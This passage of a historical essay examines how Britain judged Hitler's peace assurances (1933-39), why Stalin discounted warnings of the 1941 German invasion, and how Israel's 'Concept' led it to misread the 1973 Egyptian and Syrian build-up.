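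In that last month Grey made the reverse of Britain's 1909 error. Keith Wilson argues that reassurances from Lichnowsky, the German ambassador, gave Grey a misplaced confidence in Berlin, which let him discount increasingly alarming reports from Vienna about the coming ultimatum to Serbia. Grey had learned over the years to distrust the German government, but he trusted Lichnowsky, who was honest. Lichnowsky wanted peace, and for that reason the ministry in Berlin did not tell him what the government intended.

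## Britain and Hitler's peace speeches, 1933 to 1939

By the 1930s many people in Britain thought the Treaty of Versailles had punished Germany too harshly for the First World War. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned an air force and submarines, and kept German troops out of the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, many Britons already agreed with some of his complaints about the treaty. For the next six years he promised peace while Germany rearmed, and British ministers had to judge whether he would stop once he had undone the treaty.

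### What Hitler promised and what Germany was doing

On 17 May 1933 Hitler told the Reichstag that no war in Europe could improve matters and that Germany would destroy its weapons if other countries did the same. The United Press Association's telegraphed report, *Hitler's Speech*, quotes him as saying his generation had "suffered too much" to wish similar sufferings on others. Germany was already secretly building an air force. In October it withdrew from the Disarmament Conference in Geneva and the League of Nations.

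Much of the build-up was public by the time Hitler gave his next major peace speech, on 21 May 1935. In March Germany had announced its air force and reintroduced conscription to build an army of 36 divisions. In the speech, Hitler offered his neighbours non-aggression pacts and promised to respect the Locarno treaty of 1925, which Germany had signed freely and which kept the Rhineland demilitarised. He said that Germany did not intend to "annex Austria or incorporate that country", in the translation quoted by Dynasty Auctions. The same day, he signed a secret law on preparing the country for war. After the war, prosecutors at Nuremberg used the pledge on Austria as an exhibit, *German Assurance to Austria, May 21st, 1935*.

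German troops marched into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936. That day Hitler told the Reichstag, "We have no territorial claims to make in Europe" (Hitler, 1936). He said that France had already made the Locarno treaty meaningless by allying with the Soviet Union. The march did not contradict his new promise, since the Rhineland belonged to Germany, but it broke the one he had made ten months before.

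Germany was also gathering partners. It reached an understanding with Italy in October 1936 and in November signed the Anti-Comintern Pact with Japan, which Italy joined a year later. The pact was officially aimed at international communism, but it alarmed British planners, who doubted that Britain could fight in Europe, the Mediterranean and the Far East at once.

On 20 February 1938 Hitler gave another speech, and one newspaper ran the Australian and New Zealand Cable Association's report of it under the heading "Friendship for Britain". Three weeks later he annexed Austria. By September he was threatening war over the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia with about three million German speakers. He called it the last territorial claim he had to make in Europe and said he wanted no Czechs. Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich on 30 September to let him have it. On 21 October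 he ordered his forces to prepare to seize the rest of the Czech lands.

### Why the assurances were plausible

Until the end of 1938, a German leader who wanted only to undo the Treaty of Versailles and unite German speakers would have taken much the same steps as one who wanted to dominate Europe.

| Step | Explanation if his aims were limited | Explanation if they were not |
|---|---|---|
| Conscription and air force, 1935 | Equality with other powers | The means of conquest |
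| Rhineland, 1936 | Control of Germany's own territory | A defended western border, freeing the army to attack eastwards |
| Austria, 1938 | Union of two German-speaking countries | A position on three sides of the Czechs |
| Sudetenland, 1938 | Inclusion of three million more Germans | Removal of the Czech border forts |
| Prague, 1939 | Hard to find | Control of a foreign people and its arms industry |

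An example with invented numbers shows how little the early steps should have changed anyone's mind. Suppose a minister in early 1935 saw a 25% chance that Hitler's aims were unlimited, and thought each of the first four steps was 1.1 times as likely if those aims were unlimited as if they were limited. The four steps together would raise his estimate only to about 33%. If he thought the occupation of Prague was ten times as likely under unlimited aims, it would then raise his estimate to about 83%.

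Hitler's broken promises deserved more weight than the moves that broke them. By March 1938 he had gone back on his word about both Locarno and Austria. That was a good reason to put little trust in whatever he said next about how far he meant to go, though it didn't reveal his actual aims.

British opinion made Hitler's explanations easier to accept. In *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, Evans lists the fear of bombing, the memory of the last war and the belief that Versailles had been unjust. He adds that Hitler's anti-communism won him sympathy among Conservatives, many of whom saw the Soviet Union as the greater threat. After meeting Hitler, Lord Lothian, a Liberal peer, wrote in a letter reproduced in *Appeasement and War* (2022) that he thought a basis could be found for "assured peace in Europe for ten years".

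### What the embassy in Berlin reported

In April 1933, Hitler was already saying that he wanted a ten-year peace. Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, thought he probably meant that Germany needed peace until it was too strong for any country to challenge easily. In a despatch that month, which opens the Cabinet paper *The German Danger* (1936), Rumbold predicted that the new government would "repeat their protestations of peaceful intent" to lull other countries while its plans matured. Hitler gave his first big peace speech three weeks later.

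Rumbold relied heavily on *Mein Kampf*, in which Hitler had written that Germany could recover its lost provinces only by force, should expand towards Russia and the Baltic, and should fight its enemies one at a time. Rumbold observed that Hitler had written this in 1925, when his prospects of power were so remote that he could be candid. This is a good reason to give the book more weight than the speeches, because he then had little to gain by misleading foreign governments. Rumbold's military attaché also reported that Germany was setting up military training from the age of 12 and a body of instructors outside the regular army. This would produce a large reserve without openly breaking the treaty's rules on recruitment.

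The situation reminded Rumbold of Admiral Tirpitz, who had boasted in print after the war of disguising the purpose of his fleet until it was strong enough. Tirpitz's admissions lend some support to what Eyre Crowe had suspected in 1907, although Tirpitz, writing in retirement, may well have exaggerated his cunning.

Rumbold's successor, Sir Eric Phipps, was less certain. He listened to Hitler's radio speech on the day Germany left the League and was struck by how sincere Hitler sounded. He could believe that the German government was not planning a war then, but called the future "quite another matter". He noted that Hitler had a record of breaking promises: the Bavarian government had accused him of it in 1923, and more recently he had given the Italian ambassador a promise about propaganda in Austria that Phipps thought had turned out badly.

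In November 1933 Phipps argued that Britain could not ignore *Mein Kampf*, but could not treat it as a complete guide to Hitler's intentions either, because that would logically require a preventive war. He suggested getting the "damnably dynamic man" to sign an agreement, which Hitler, through some oddity of character, might even feel bound to honour. Phipps distrusted Hitler but hoped that such an assurance might restrain Germany for a time.

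Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, circulated these reports to the cabinet in January 1936, seven weeks before Germany remilitarised the Rhineland. He wrote that Hitler aimed to destroy the peace settlement and make Germany the dominant power in Europe, and that only the form and direction of its expansion remained in doubt. Eden concluded that Britain must speed up its rearmament and meanwhile consider whether an honourable and safe arrangement with Germany was still possible.

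### The naval agreement of 1935

Britain already had one signed agreement with Hitler. On 18 June 1935, four weeks after his second peace speech, Germany promised to limit its navy to 35% of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets. To anyone who remembered the naval race before 1914, this looked like a sacrifice made in good faith, because Lord Haldane had failed to get a much smaller concession in Berlin in 1912.

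The concession required Germany to give up almost nothing at the time. Versailles had allowed it to keep ships totalling about 108,000 tons in service, and no submarines. The new limit of 35% of British tonnage, or about 420,000 tons, let Germany nearly quadruple its navy. It could also build submarines up to 45% of the British total, and more in some circumstances. German shipyards would need years to reach these ceilings. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after signing, so it had started building before it had permission.

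In Andrew Kydd's model, described above, a concession that gives up so little is no evidence of peaceful intentions, because a hostile state would make it too. Germany also gained politically. Britain had joined France and Italy in condemning German rearmament in April, but in June it approved part of that rearmament without consulting France.

Still, the naval agreement suggested that Hitler did not intend to begin by challenging Britain at sea, which was useful to an Admiralty that also had to worry about Japan. But it could not show whether he planned to conquer eastern Europe, since a ruler who did had as much reason to stay on good terms with Britain as one who did not. In January 1939 Hitler approved a shipbuilding programme far larger than the agreement allowed, and in April he renounced the agreement.

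### Counting German aircraft

British ministers feared German bombers more than German ships, but their estimates of the German air force were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, told the House of Commons that Germany had less than half of Britain's air strength in Europe. He expected Britain to still have a margin of nearly 50% a year later. In March 1935 Hitler told two visiting British ministers that Germany had already matched Britain's air strength. He was exaggerating, but German production was growing much faster than the Air Ministry had forecast. On 22 May 1935, the day after Hitler's speech about non-aggression pacts, Baldwin admitted that his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong".

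Later estimates were too high. In 1937 planners assumed that Germany could drop about 600 tons of bombs a day on Britain for 60 days. They allowed 50 casualties per ton, based on a few raids during the First World War. This came to 1.8 million casualties, of whom they expected a third to die. German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the entire Second World War.

British planners mistook the German air force, which was built largely to support an army, for one that could destroy London. Counting its aircraft more accurately would not have corrected this error. In August 1938 it had about 2,900 front-line aircraft, but fewer than 1,700 were ready for operations, and its bombers would have had to fly from distant bases in Germany. That September, General Hellmuth Felmy, who had to plan for an air war against Britain, reported that he could not win one with the forces available.

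The low estimates made rearmament seem less urgent in 1934, and the high ones made war in 1938 look ruinous. Even Winston Churchill, who attacked the government for arming too slowly, wrongly assumed that the Germans feared bombing as much as the British did, a mistake the historian Donald Watt pointed out, according to Peden in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*.

### From Munich to Prague

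Neville Chamberlain, prime minister since May 1937, flew to Germany three times in September 1938 to settle the Sudeten crisis. After the first visit he wrote to his sister, in a letter quoted by the History News Network, that Hitler "could be relied upon" to keep a promise. After the Munich conference he got Hitler to sign a short declaration that the Munich agreement and the 1935 naval agreement symbolized their peoples' wish never to fight each other again.

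Hitler continued to describe his aims as national. In January 1939 he said in *Hitler's Address to the Reichstag on the Anniversary of Coming to Power* that Germany had only secured self-determination for ten million Germans and did "not pose a threat to anyone". On 15 March his army occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands, where about seven million Czechs lived. The claim to be uniting Germans couldn't explain this, and Hitler had said only months earlier that he wanted no Czechs.

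Chamberlain's first response to the occupation of Prague was mild. He told the Commons that Britain's promise to guarantee Czechoslovakia had lapsed because Slovakia had declared independence the day before. Two days later, in Birmingham, he asked whether the occupation was a step towards an attempt "to dominate the world by force". On 31 March he promised British support to Poland. Peden's survey of the historians cites Robert Rhodes James's finding that Churchill's warnings failed to convince the Commons until the occupation.

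On 28 April, Hitler told the Reichstag that he had removed a source of danger in central Europe by occupying Czech territory, and he denied breaking the Munich agreement (extract published as *No. 21*; Hitler, 1939). But Munich had already taken away Czechoslovakia's border defences, so the country was hardly a threat to Germany. That made it harder to explain the occupation as the act of a government with limited aims seeking security.

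Hitler's occupation of Prague in March 1939 was good evidence that he wanted more than the union of all Germans, but much weaker evidence about whether a British promise would deter him from attacking Poland. In August, nine days before he invaded Poland, he signed a pact with the Soviet Union. The pact freed him from the danger of a major war on two fronts and showed that his anti-communism did not govern his alliances.

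### Credulous, or buying time?

In the summer of 1940 three journalists published *Guilty Men*, a bestselling polemic that accused Chamberlain of trusting Hitler and neglecting rearmament. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, reject the first charge. They argue that a state may make concessions to resolve a grievance, to free itself to face a greater threat, or to gain time to arm, and that Britain's aim was mainly the last. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. These leaders thought the balance of power had shifted towards Germany by 1936 and that rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade.

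The reports from Berlin support much of this. Rumbold's despatch and Eden's covering note show that the cabinet had been warned. Planning for rearmament also began early. The National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville* dates the cabinet's defence requirements committee to November 1933. At the time of Munich only about five British fighter squadrons had the modern Hurricane, but by the summer of 1939 there were 26 squadrons of modern fighters. As Peden writes, Chamberlain's government ordered the aircraft that won the Battle of Britain.

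But gaining a useful year doesn't show that Chamberlain went to Munich to get it. Ripsman and Levy's thesis drew replies from Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence*, and much of the evidence about Chamberlain fits it badly. Richards (1967), in *British policy in Europe from the Munich Agreement to the Polish Guarantee*, emphasises Chamberlain's stubborn belief that he could pacify Hitler. A second History News Network essay argues that he saw the declaration signed after Munich as the beginning of lasting trust between Britain and Germany. According to Peden, even James Levy, a historian sympathetic to Chamberlain, thinks appeasement was meant first to prevent war and only secondarily to delay it.

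Chamberlain's public words are weak evidence of whether he trusted Hitler. He announced "peace for our time" when he returned from Munich, but a prime minister secretly playing for time would also have wanted to sound hopeful. The letter to his sister is better evidence, because he had no obvious reason to deceive her. He wrote it before his second meeting with Hitler, who then raised his demands, so it may not describe what Chamberlain thought by the end of the month. However, he still asked for the declaration after that meeting. Keren Yarhi-Milo's chapter *British Decision Makers' Perceptions of Nazi Germany's Intentions* also finds that vivid evidence influenced such judgements more than military capabilities did.

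Lord Home, then Chamberlain's parliamentary aide, later explained the declaration differently. He recalled Chamberlain saying that if Hitler kept it, all would be well, and if he broke it, the Americans would see what kind of man he was. This resembles Phipps's advice of 1933, and it is a sensible reason to seek a promise one doubts, because a precise public promise makes a later breach easier to recognise. But Home was recalling the remark after events had made it look wise, so his account can't outweigh the letter.

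Another test of the "buying time" thesis is how hard Britain worked to use the time, and the record is mixed. Fighter production rose quickly, but the cabinet did not commit to equipping a large army for the continent until early 1939. Defenders of the policy reply that faster spending would have damaged the economy Britain needed for a long war. Peden notes that even John Maynard Keynes worried in 1937 that borrowing for arms might cause inflation. John Charmley has argued that aircraft built sooner would have been obsolescent. *When states appease* (2014) attributes the slow pace to electoral and party pressure on Chamberlain to spend money at home, which he used appeasement to reconcile with the need for security.

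Alastair Parker, whose work Peden also surveys, accepts that Chamberlain had limited room for manoeuvre but finds that he chose conciliation over resistance whenever he had a choice. Zara Steiner says he hoped for the best and prepared for the worst, but put more effort into hoping. Their view seems closer to the evidence than either extreme. Ripsman and Levy are persuasive about the officials and ministers who distrusted Hitler from the start, but less persuasive about Chamberlain in the autumn of 1938, when he seems to have believed an assurance that his own ambassadors had given the cabinet reason to doubt. Britain kept building fighters during those months, which limited the damage.

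## Stalin and the German army on his border, 1941

In August 1939 Hitler's Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact not to attack each other. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, took the opportunity to annex eastern Poland, the Baltic states and parts of Finland and Romania, and he supplied Germany with grain, oil and metals during its war with Britain. On 18 December 1940 Hitler signed a directive, code-named Barbarossa, to crush the Soviet Union even before the war with Britain was over. The attack came on 22 June 1941 and caught Soviet aircraft on the ground and soldiers in their barracks. Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, mentions a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin received. Stalin knew that a German army was gathering on his border, but he misjudged its purpose, or at least when Hitler would use it.

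### The build-up and the new allies

According to the US Army's *German Campaign in Russia* (1955), the German general staff moved its divisions east in four main waves, beginning in February 1941. They travelled at a moderate pace to avoid attention and assembled well back from the border. General Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, told Hitler that the movement would be hard to conceal from mid-April onward. Most of the troops reached their starting positions in a few night marches just before the attack.

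The table compares the number of German divisions in the east that took part in the invasion with two Soviet estimates. The counts don't cover exactly the same areas.

| Date | German divisions in the east | Soviet estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1940 | 47 | |
| Mid-March 1941 | 56 | |
| End of March | 74 | |
| 20 May | 91 | 101–111 (border troops, late May) |
| 2 June | 100 | 120–122 (military intelligence, 1 June) |
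| 22 June | 124, with 24 more in reserve or on the way | |

The border troops' figure comes from Military Review's *Intelligence about German troops near our border*. The military historian Viktor Gavrilov gives the estimate for 1 June in *Канун войны* (The Eve of War). That estimate was probably too high when Soviet officers made it, and about right three weeks later.

Soviet intelligence made a worse mistake about the rest of the German army. The same assessment put another 122 to 126 divisions opposite Britain and more than 40 in reserve, although Germany had only a little over 200 divisions in total. Anyone who believed these figures would have thought Hitler was giving as much attention to Britain as to the Soviet Union. Mikhail Meltyukhov, in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* (Stalin's Missed Chance), writes that Soviet intelligence had been exaggerating German strength for several years. At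 the end of 1938, for example, it estimated that Germany had 7,300 tanks, but eight months later Germany had fewer than 3,500.

These inflated totals may also have made the army on the border look too small to attack. According to Gavrilov, the Soviet General Staff expected Germany and its allies to invade with 230 to 240 divisions. An officer who compared that with 120 German divisions could conclude that the buildup was little more than half complete.

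Germany was gathering allies at the same time. It had signed the Tripartite Pact, a promise of mutual help, with Italy and Japan in September 1940. Hungary, Romania and Slovakia joined in November, and Bulgaria in March 1941. Finland stayed out of the pact but let German troops cross its territory to and from occupied Norway. In his directive for the invasion, Hitler counted on Romania and Finland to fight on its two wings.

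Again there was a harmless explanation for the German troops in Romania and Finland, because Germany needed Romania's oil and had to supply its garrison in Norway. Romania and Finland had also lost land to Stalin in 1940, so they had their own reasons to want a protector. Steury summarises the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky's view that Stalin saw the annexed territories as a barrier behind which he could rearm. If so, annexing land as a precaution helped bring German troops to both ends of the Soviet frontier.

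### What the Germans said the troops were for

On Hitler's instructions, the German command presented the eastern concentration as a huge feint to distract Britain before an invasion. It said the divisions in Poland were resting and training out of range of British bombers and would eventually return west. The story was clever because it let Soviet observers see the troops and still draw the wrong conclusion. But it became less plausible with every division that arrived, since each would have to go back west before it could cross the Channel.

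Hitler may also have given Stalin this explanation directly. In *What Stalin Knew*, the book that Steury's article reviews, the retired CIA officer David Murphy reprints two letters supposedly from Hitler. The writer says that the troops are sheltering from British bombs and hiding preparations to invade England, and promises "on my honor as a head of state" not to attack the Soviet Union. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, he also warns that rogue German units might invade against his wishes.

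Murphy found the letters in published Russian sources, and their authenticity is disputed. Steury thinks they are hard to dismiss out of hand, while a reviewer for HistoryNet complained that Murphy's brief discussion raised more questions than it answered. The passage about rogue units matches Stalin's fear in June that German generals wanted to start a war behind Hitler's back. The letter may have given him that idea, or someone who knew about his fear may have composed the letter afterwards. Stalin's mistake can be explained without the letters, so an account of it shouldn't depend on them.

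For a while, events in the Balkans also partly explained the German troop movements. Germany attacked Yugoslavia and Greece on 6 April, and some of the troops who had passed through Romania and Bulgaria were on their way to fight there. When the fighting ended, most of these divisions went north to rest and refit for the attack on the Soviet Union, but their return looked like the end of a campaign.

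The most durable explanation was that Hitler wanted concessions and had massed his army to frighten Stalin into making them. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told talkative British contacts that he had drawn up a list of demands, and Joseph Goebbels's propaganda staff spread a rumour that Hitler would ask for a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Unlike the story about Britain, this one could explain any number of divisions. Further growth in the army was therefore about as likely if Hitler wanted concessions as if he planned to invade.

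### Waiting for the ultimatum

Stalin expected an ultimatum before any attack, because Hitler would have to name any concessions he wanted. That would give Stalin some time to negotiate or mobilise. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, traces this expectation to two arguments. Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, so Hitler would surely defeat Britain first. Germany was also short of raw materials, and an invasion would interrupt its supplies from the Soviet Union. Stalin had these facts right, but Hitler expected to win in a few months and seize the supplies.

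Stalin made a different mistake from Chamberlain, who had believed that Hitler would keep a promise. Stalin seems to have relied more on his own idea of Hitler's interests than on Hitler's word. He thought a war would come eventually but doubted that it would come in 1941.

The ultimatum story reached Moscow through apparently separate channels. Gavrilov lists two agents in Berlin, known as Starshina and Korsikanets, who usually sent serious information, and a double agent, Litseist. But the Germans had planted the story, so the three reports were little better evidence than one, even though the Berlin agents were honest.

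Wrong invasion dates made the story more attractive. Weapons and Warfare counts at least fourteen specific dates that agents had reported and that passed without an attack. Each one made the next warning easier to ignore. But Germany was planning an attack, so many of these reports weren't false alarms in the usual sense. Hitler had ordered preparations to be complete by 15 May, then postponed the invasion by several weeks because of the Balkan campaign, and did not settle on 22 June until 30 April. An agent who reported a May date could have been nearly right when he sent his message.

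Stalin moved extra armies west and approved the camouflage of airfields, but he wouldn't let troops occupy their fighting positions near the border. General Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, cancelled one local commander's order to occupy them because it might provoke the Germans into an armed clash. The troops assigned to hold the frontier were stationed 10 to 50 kilometres behind it and needed three to nine hours, sometimes more, to reach their positions. The armies in the western district received the order to man them less than two hours before the Germans attacked.

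Stalin had some reason for restraint, since a frightened neighbour might have attacked if the Red Army had moved forward. But restraint badly weakened Soviet defences, and it could help only if Hitler had not yet decided to attack. Refusing to man the border gave Hitler one less pretext, but he invented one anyway, claiming on 22 June that Soviet troops had attacked first.

### Why Stalin discounted the British warnings

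By the spring of 1941 Britain had no other great power fighting beside it and was losing in the Mediterranean. A war between Germany and the Soviet Union would help Britain, so Stalin had reason to expect British warnings of a German attack whether or not one was coming.

British diplomacy added to Stalin's distrust of Britain. On 18 April the British ambassador, Sir Stafford Cripps, gave the Soviet government a memorandum in which he suggested that some people in Britain might be tempted to end the war on German terms if it dragged on, which would leave Hitler free to expand eastwards. According to Gavrilov, Soviet leaders took it as a hint of a deal against them. The next day Cripps delivered a letter in which Churchill warned Stalin that Germany was preparing to attack. On 10 May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi party, flew to Scotland, apparently hoping to arrange a peace. The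 British government rejected his proposals but said little in public, and Stalin wondered what it was hiding.

Britain wanted Stalin in the war, so he was right to give its warnings little weight. Because Britain would have warned him whether or not Hitler planned to attack, the warnings should have left his estimate roughly unchanged. Instead, he treated them as signs of a plot and became more confident that Hitler would not attack. Steury remarks that even a slight ambiguity or suspicion of an ulterior motive confirmed Stalin's belief in the conspiracy.

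Churchill's letter also made a specific claim that Soviet agents could try to check, so Stalin did not have to rely on Churchill's word alone. The letter said that Germany had begun moving three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland when it thought it had Yugoslavia under control, and had halted the move on learning of a coup in Belgrade. The planned move suggested that Hitler had meant to turn against the Soviet Union as soon as the Balkans were quiet. An interested party can still supply useful evidence if the recipient can verify it some other way.

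### Reports written for Stalin

The officials who should have corrected Stalin had good reason to agree with him. Ivan Proskurov, who ran Soviet military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot Proskurov in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, held back or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views and did well afterwards. In March 1941 Golikov sent Stalin a summary that included fairly accurate accounts of German invasion plans, but concluded that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation from British or even German intelligence.

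The report presented German forces in the east and the west as roughly equal, which had a similar effect. The officers reported most of the troops who were on the Soviet border, but they also wrote that Germany was rebuilding its main force in the west for an operation against Britain. Stalin could therefore find support for his own opinion in the report's figures.

Soviet ambassadors had also learned that it was risky to warn Stalin of an attack. On 21 June Ivan Maisky, in London, told Moscow that he still considered an attack unlikely, although British officials had given him details of the German concentrations. Vladimir Dekanozov, in Berlin, finally reported that an invasion was imminent, but Stalin decided that British agents had fooled the ambassador. When Stalin was shown another report that the attack would come on 22 June, he called it a British provocation and told his staff to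 find and punish its author.

Zhukov later recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong might be "taken to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police. Agreement among Stalin's advisers is therefore very weak evidence that he was right. Stalin would have done better to read the raw reports instead of the summaries, but he distrusted the raw reports too.

### The TASS statement

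On 14 June Soviet newspapers printed a statement from TASS, the government news agency, now available in English as *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear* (TASS, 1941). TASS denied that Germany had made any demands and called rumours of a German attack baseless. It attributed the latest German troop movements to the end of the Balkan campaign, adding that one must suppose they had "nothing to do with Soviet-German relations".

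The statement gave Germany an assurance and invited a reply. If Hitler meant to keep the peace, he could easily publish a matching denial, and if he wanted concessions, he could now name them. Some Soviet readers understood this. A person interviewed by the oral-history project Centropa remembered that "smart people" thought the government was waiting for the Germans to confirm their loyalty to the pact.

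Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, gave the text to the German ambassador, but Berlin offered no matching assurance. The *Analytical List of Documents*, an index of German diplomatic papers, shows that on 15 June the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, was already preparing Hungary for a break with the Soviet Union. Goebbels wrote in his diary on 18 June that Molotov had asked to visit Berlin and that the Germans had put him off. He called the request naive. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official in the German Foreign Ministry, feared that Stalin might make a generous offer at the last minute. When Dekanozov called on him, Weizsäcker had a map of the Near East spread out, as if Germany were busy planning against the British there. On 21 June Ribbentrop left Berlin so that nobody could hand him a Soviet protest.

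This silence should have worried Stalin more than another few divisions would have. A blackmailer may delay talks to increase the pressure, but he has to open them eventually. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Stalin thought there was an 80% chance that Hitler wanted concessions and a 20% chance that he would attack. Suppose also that a blackmailer would stay silent for a week after such an invitation 30% of the time, and an attacker 95% of the time. After a week of silence, Stalin should have raised his estimate of the chance of attack to about 44%. That would justify manning the border if doing so carried only a modest risk.

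*German Denial*, a newspaper article of 20 June 1941, reports that German officials publicly denied that their troops had begun to invade the Soviet Union or that any clash had taken place. The denial was true when they made it, but it did not rule out a later attack, and Germany invaded on Sunday, 22 June.

Stalin's attempts to reassure Hitler probably could not have worked. Germany's ambassador in Moscow had written to Berlin on 24 May that Soviet policy aimed to avoid a conflict. Meltyukhov argues instead that the Red Army was preparing its own attack for that summer, though he calls part of his case a working hypothesis. Steury writes that few historians would say the Red Army was ready for a grand offensive. Hitler's generals were not acting out of fear, and Halder remarked that they could not expect the Soviets to do them the favour of attacking.

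### Noise or deception?

Two books offer competing explanations of surprise attacks. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter studied Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one asking a consulate to report where ships were moored in the harbour. But Japanese agents were also asking about ports elsewhere, and other evidence pointed to attacks in South-East Asia, which Japan was also preparing. Wohlstetter called the useful evidence signals and the irrelevant or misleading material noise. She argued that signals are easy to tell from noise only after the attack has shown which evidence mattered.

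In a 1973 study of the German invasion, Barton Whaley put more weight on the attacker's efforts. According to *Book Reviews : Codeword Barbarossa*, he argued that Hitler achieved surprise through a deliberate campaign to hide his intentions. On this view, a victim of deception may have a clear answer that explains most of what he sees but is wrong, rather than being confused.

Soviet intelligence certainly received many misleading reports. Meltyukhov complains that the published Soviet documents favour reports that turned out to be right, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. He points out that one of the best early reports, sent from Berlin at the end of December 1940, said Hitler would attack in March, and that a follow-up message said Germany would defeat Britain first. Richard Sorge, the Soviet spy in Tokyo, unknowingly passed on disinformation from the German embassy.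 Murphy may also have counted some ordinary troop movements as warnings, so the figure of 87 is probably too high.

Noise in its intelligence helps explain why the Soviet command expected the main German attack too far south. Intelligence officers noticed that Germany was reinforcing its troops in Poland, but Gavrilov finds that reports of threats from the south and south-west obscured this build-up. Stalin already believed that Hitler would go first for Ukraine's food and industry. Soviet commanders did not conclude until the fifth day of the war that the main German effort was further north, through Belorussia.

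Whaley's account fits better on the question of whether Hitler would attack without warning. Stalin had one explanation, blackmail, rather than many competing ones, and he used it to dismiss evidence that should have counted against it. Many British officials also believed in the ultimatum, and some kept believing in it even after codebreakers had intercepted German orders for war. They had no reason to fear Stalin's secret police, so the theory must have been persuasive on its own merits.

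The Germans were also lucky that Stalin already believed Hitler would not risk a second front and had frightened his advisers out of challenging him. Their deception gave him an explanation for the growing army on the border that fit this belief.

The theory that Germany was bluffing explained least well the small preparations that Germany had no reason to display as part of a bluff. German officers' families were leaving the border zone. Soviet officers learned that German saboteurs had orders to report to German units on Soviet soil once their work was done. On 20 June the harbour master at Riga reported that all 25 German ships in the port were getting ready to leave the next day, with their cargoes only partly loaded or unloaded. He asked whether to stop them. Stalin let them go because holding them might have given Hitler an excuse for war.

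## Israel and the Egyptian and Syrian build-up, 1973

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the war of June 1967, and both countries said openly that they would get the land back. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had promised that 1971 would be the decisive year and then let it pass without fighting, so by 1973 few Israeli officials took his threats seriously. They thought he knew he could not win, and his army appeared to be on a training exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked together on 6 October 1973, during the fast of Yom Kippur. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* gives the number of Israeli soldiers killed in the war as 2,688.

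### The Concept

Israeli military intelligence relied on a theory that became known as "the Concept". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise attack, the first part of the theory was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and especially to put Israel's main airfields out of action. The second part was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

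The first part began as a fair summary of Egyptian thinking. The Israeli air force had destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground on the first morning of the 1967 war, and Egyptian commanders did not want to cross the Suez Canal into Sinai while Israel controlled the sky. They asked the Soviet Union for long-range bombers and for missiles that could reach Israeli cities. Israel knew this from good sources, including Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the previous president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan worked for Sadat and spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

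This part went out of date in October 1972, when Sadat told his generals that he would fight with the weapons Egypt had. He dismissed the war minister, who had objected. Sadat now planned to seize a narrow strip on the far side of the canal rather than reconquer all of Sinai by force. He meant to hold the strip under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles on his own bank and let the shock of war bring the United States and Israel to negotiate. This plan did not require bombing Israeli airfields. Soviet Scud missiles also reached Egypt in the summer of 1973, so Egypt had partly met even the old condition.

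The second part stayed true, since Syria did wait for Egypt, but it extended the mistake about Egypt to a second front. An analyst who was sure Egypt would not fight could dismiss whatever the Syrian army did without looking for a reason for it in Syria.

### Planning, talks and the spring alert

Egypt and Syria put their forces under a joint command in January 1973. In late August their senior officers met secretly in Alexandria to compare possible dates for an attack, and Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, then chose October.

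Sadat was also talking to Washington. His national security adviser, Hafez Ismail, secretly met Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's adviser, near New York in February and near Paris in May. Ismail wanted Israel to leave all of Sinai. Kissinger did not expect progress before the Israeli elections that autumn and was in no hurry. Sadat seems to have been sincere about the talks, though they may look like a cover story in hindsight. He wanted Sinai back, and war was his other way of getting it, so the failure of the talks made an attack more likely.

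Israeli officials found the stalemate comfortable. In February, Yitzhak Rabin, the ambassador in Washington, told Kissinger, "Everything in the Middle East is fine", according to Shalom (2024) in *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*.

In April several sources, including Marwan, warned that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, told the cabinet on 24 April that this was very unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was less sure and put the army on an alert called Blue-White that lasted until August. The army called up some reservists and formed new units ahead of schedule. Estimates of the cost range from about $10 million to $35 million. Egypt did not attack, and Zeira's reputation rose.

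This may not have been a false alarm. Sadat later said he had not intended to fight in May, but other accounts say he postponed an attack because Syria was not ready. If he did, the sources who gave a May date were right when they gave it, as were some of the agents who reported a May date to Stalin in 1941. Zeira's forecast would then have come true for a reason he had not foreseen.

### The last fortnight

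On 13 September Israeli pilots shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft. When Syria then reinforced its front, Israeli officers could explain the move as fear of another clash or preparation for limited retaliation. The table lists what followed.

| Date | Event | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan secretly tells the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian units are in position to attack | Syria would not fight without Egypt |
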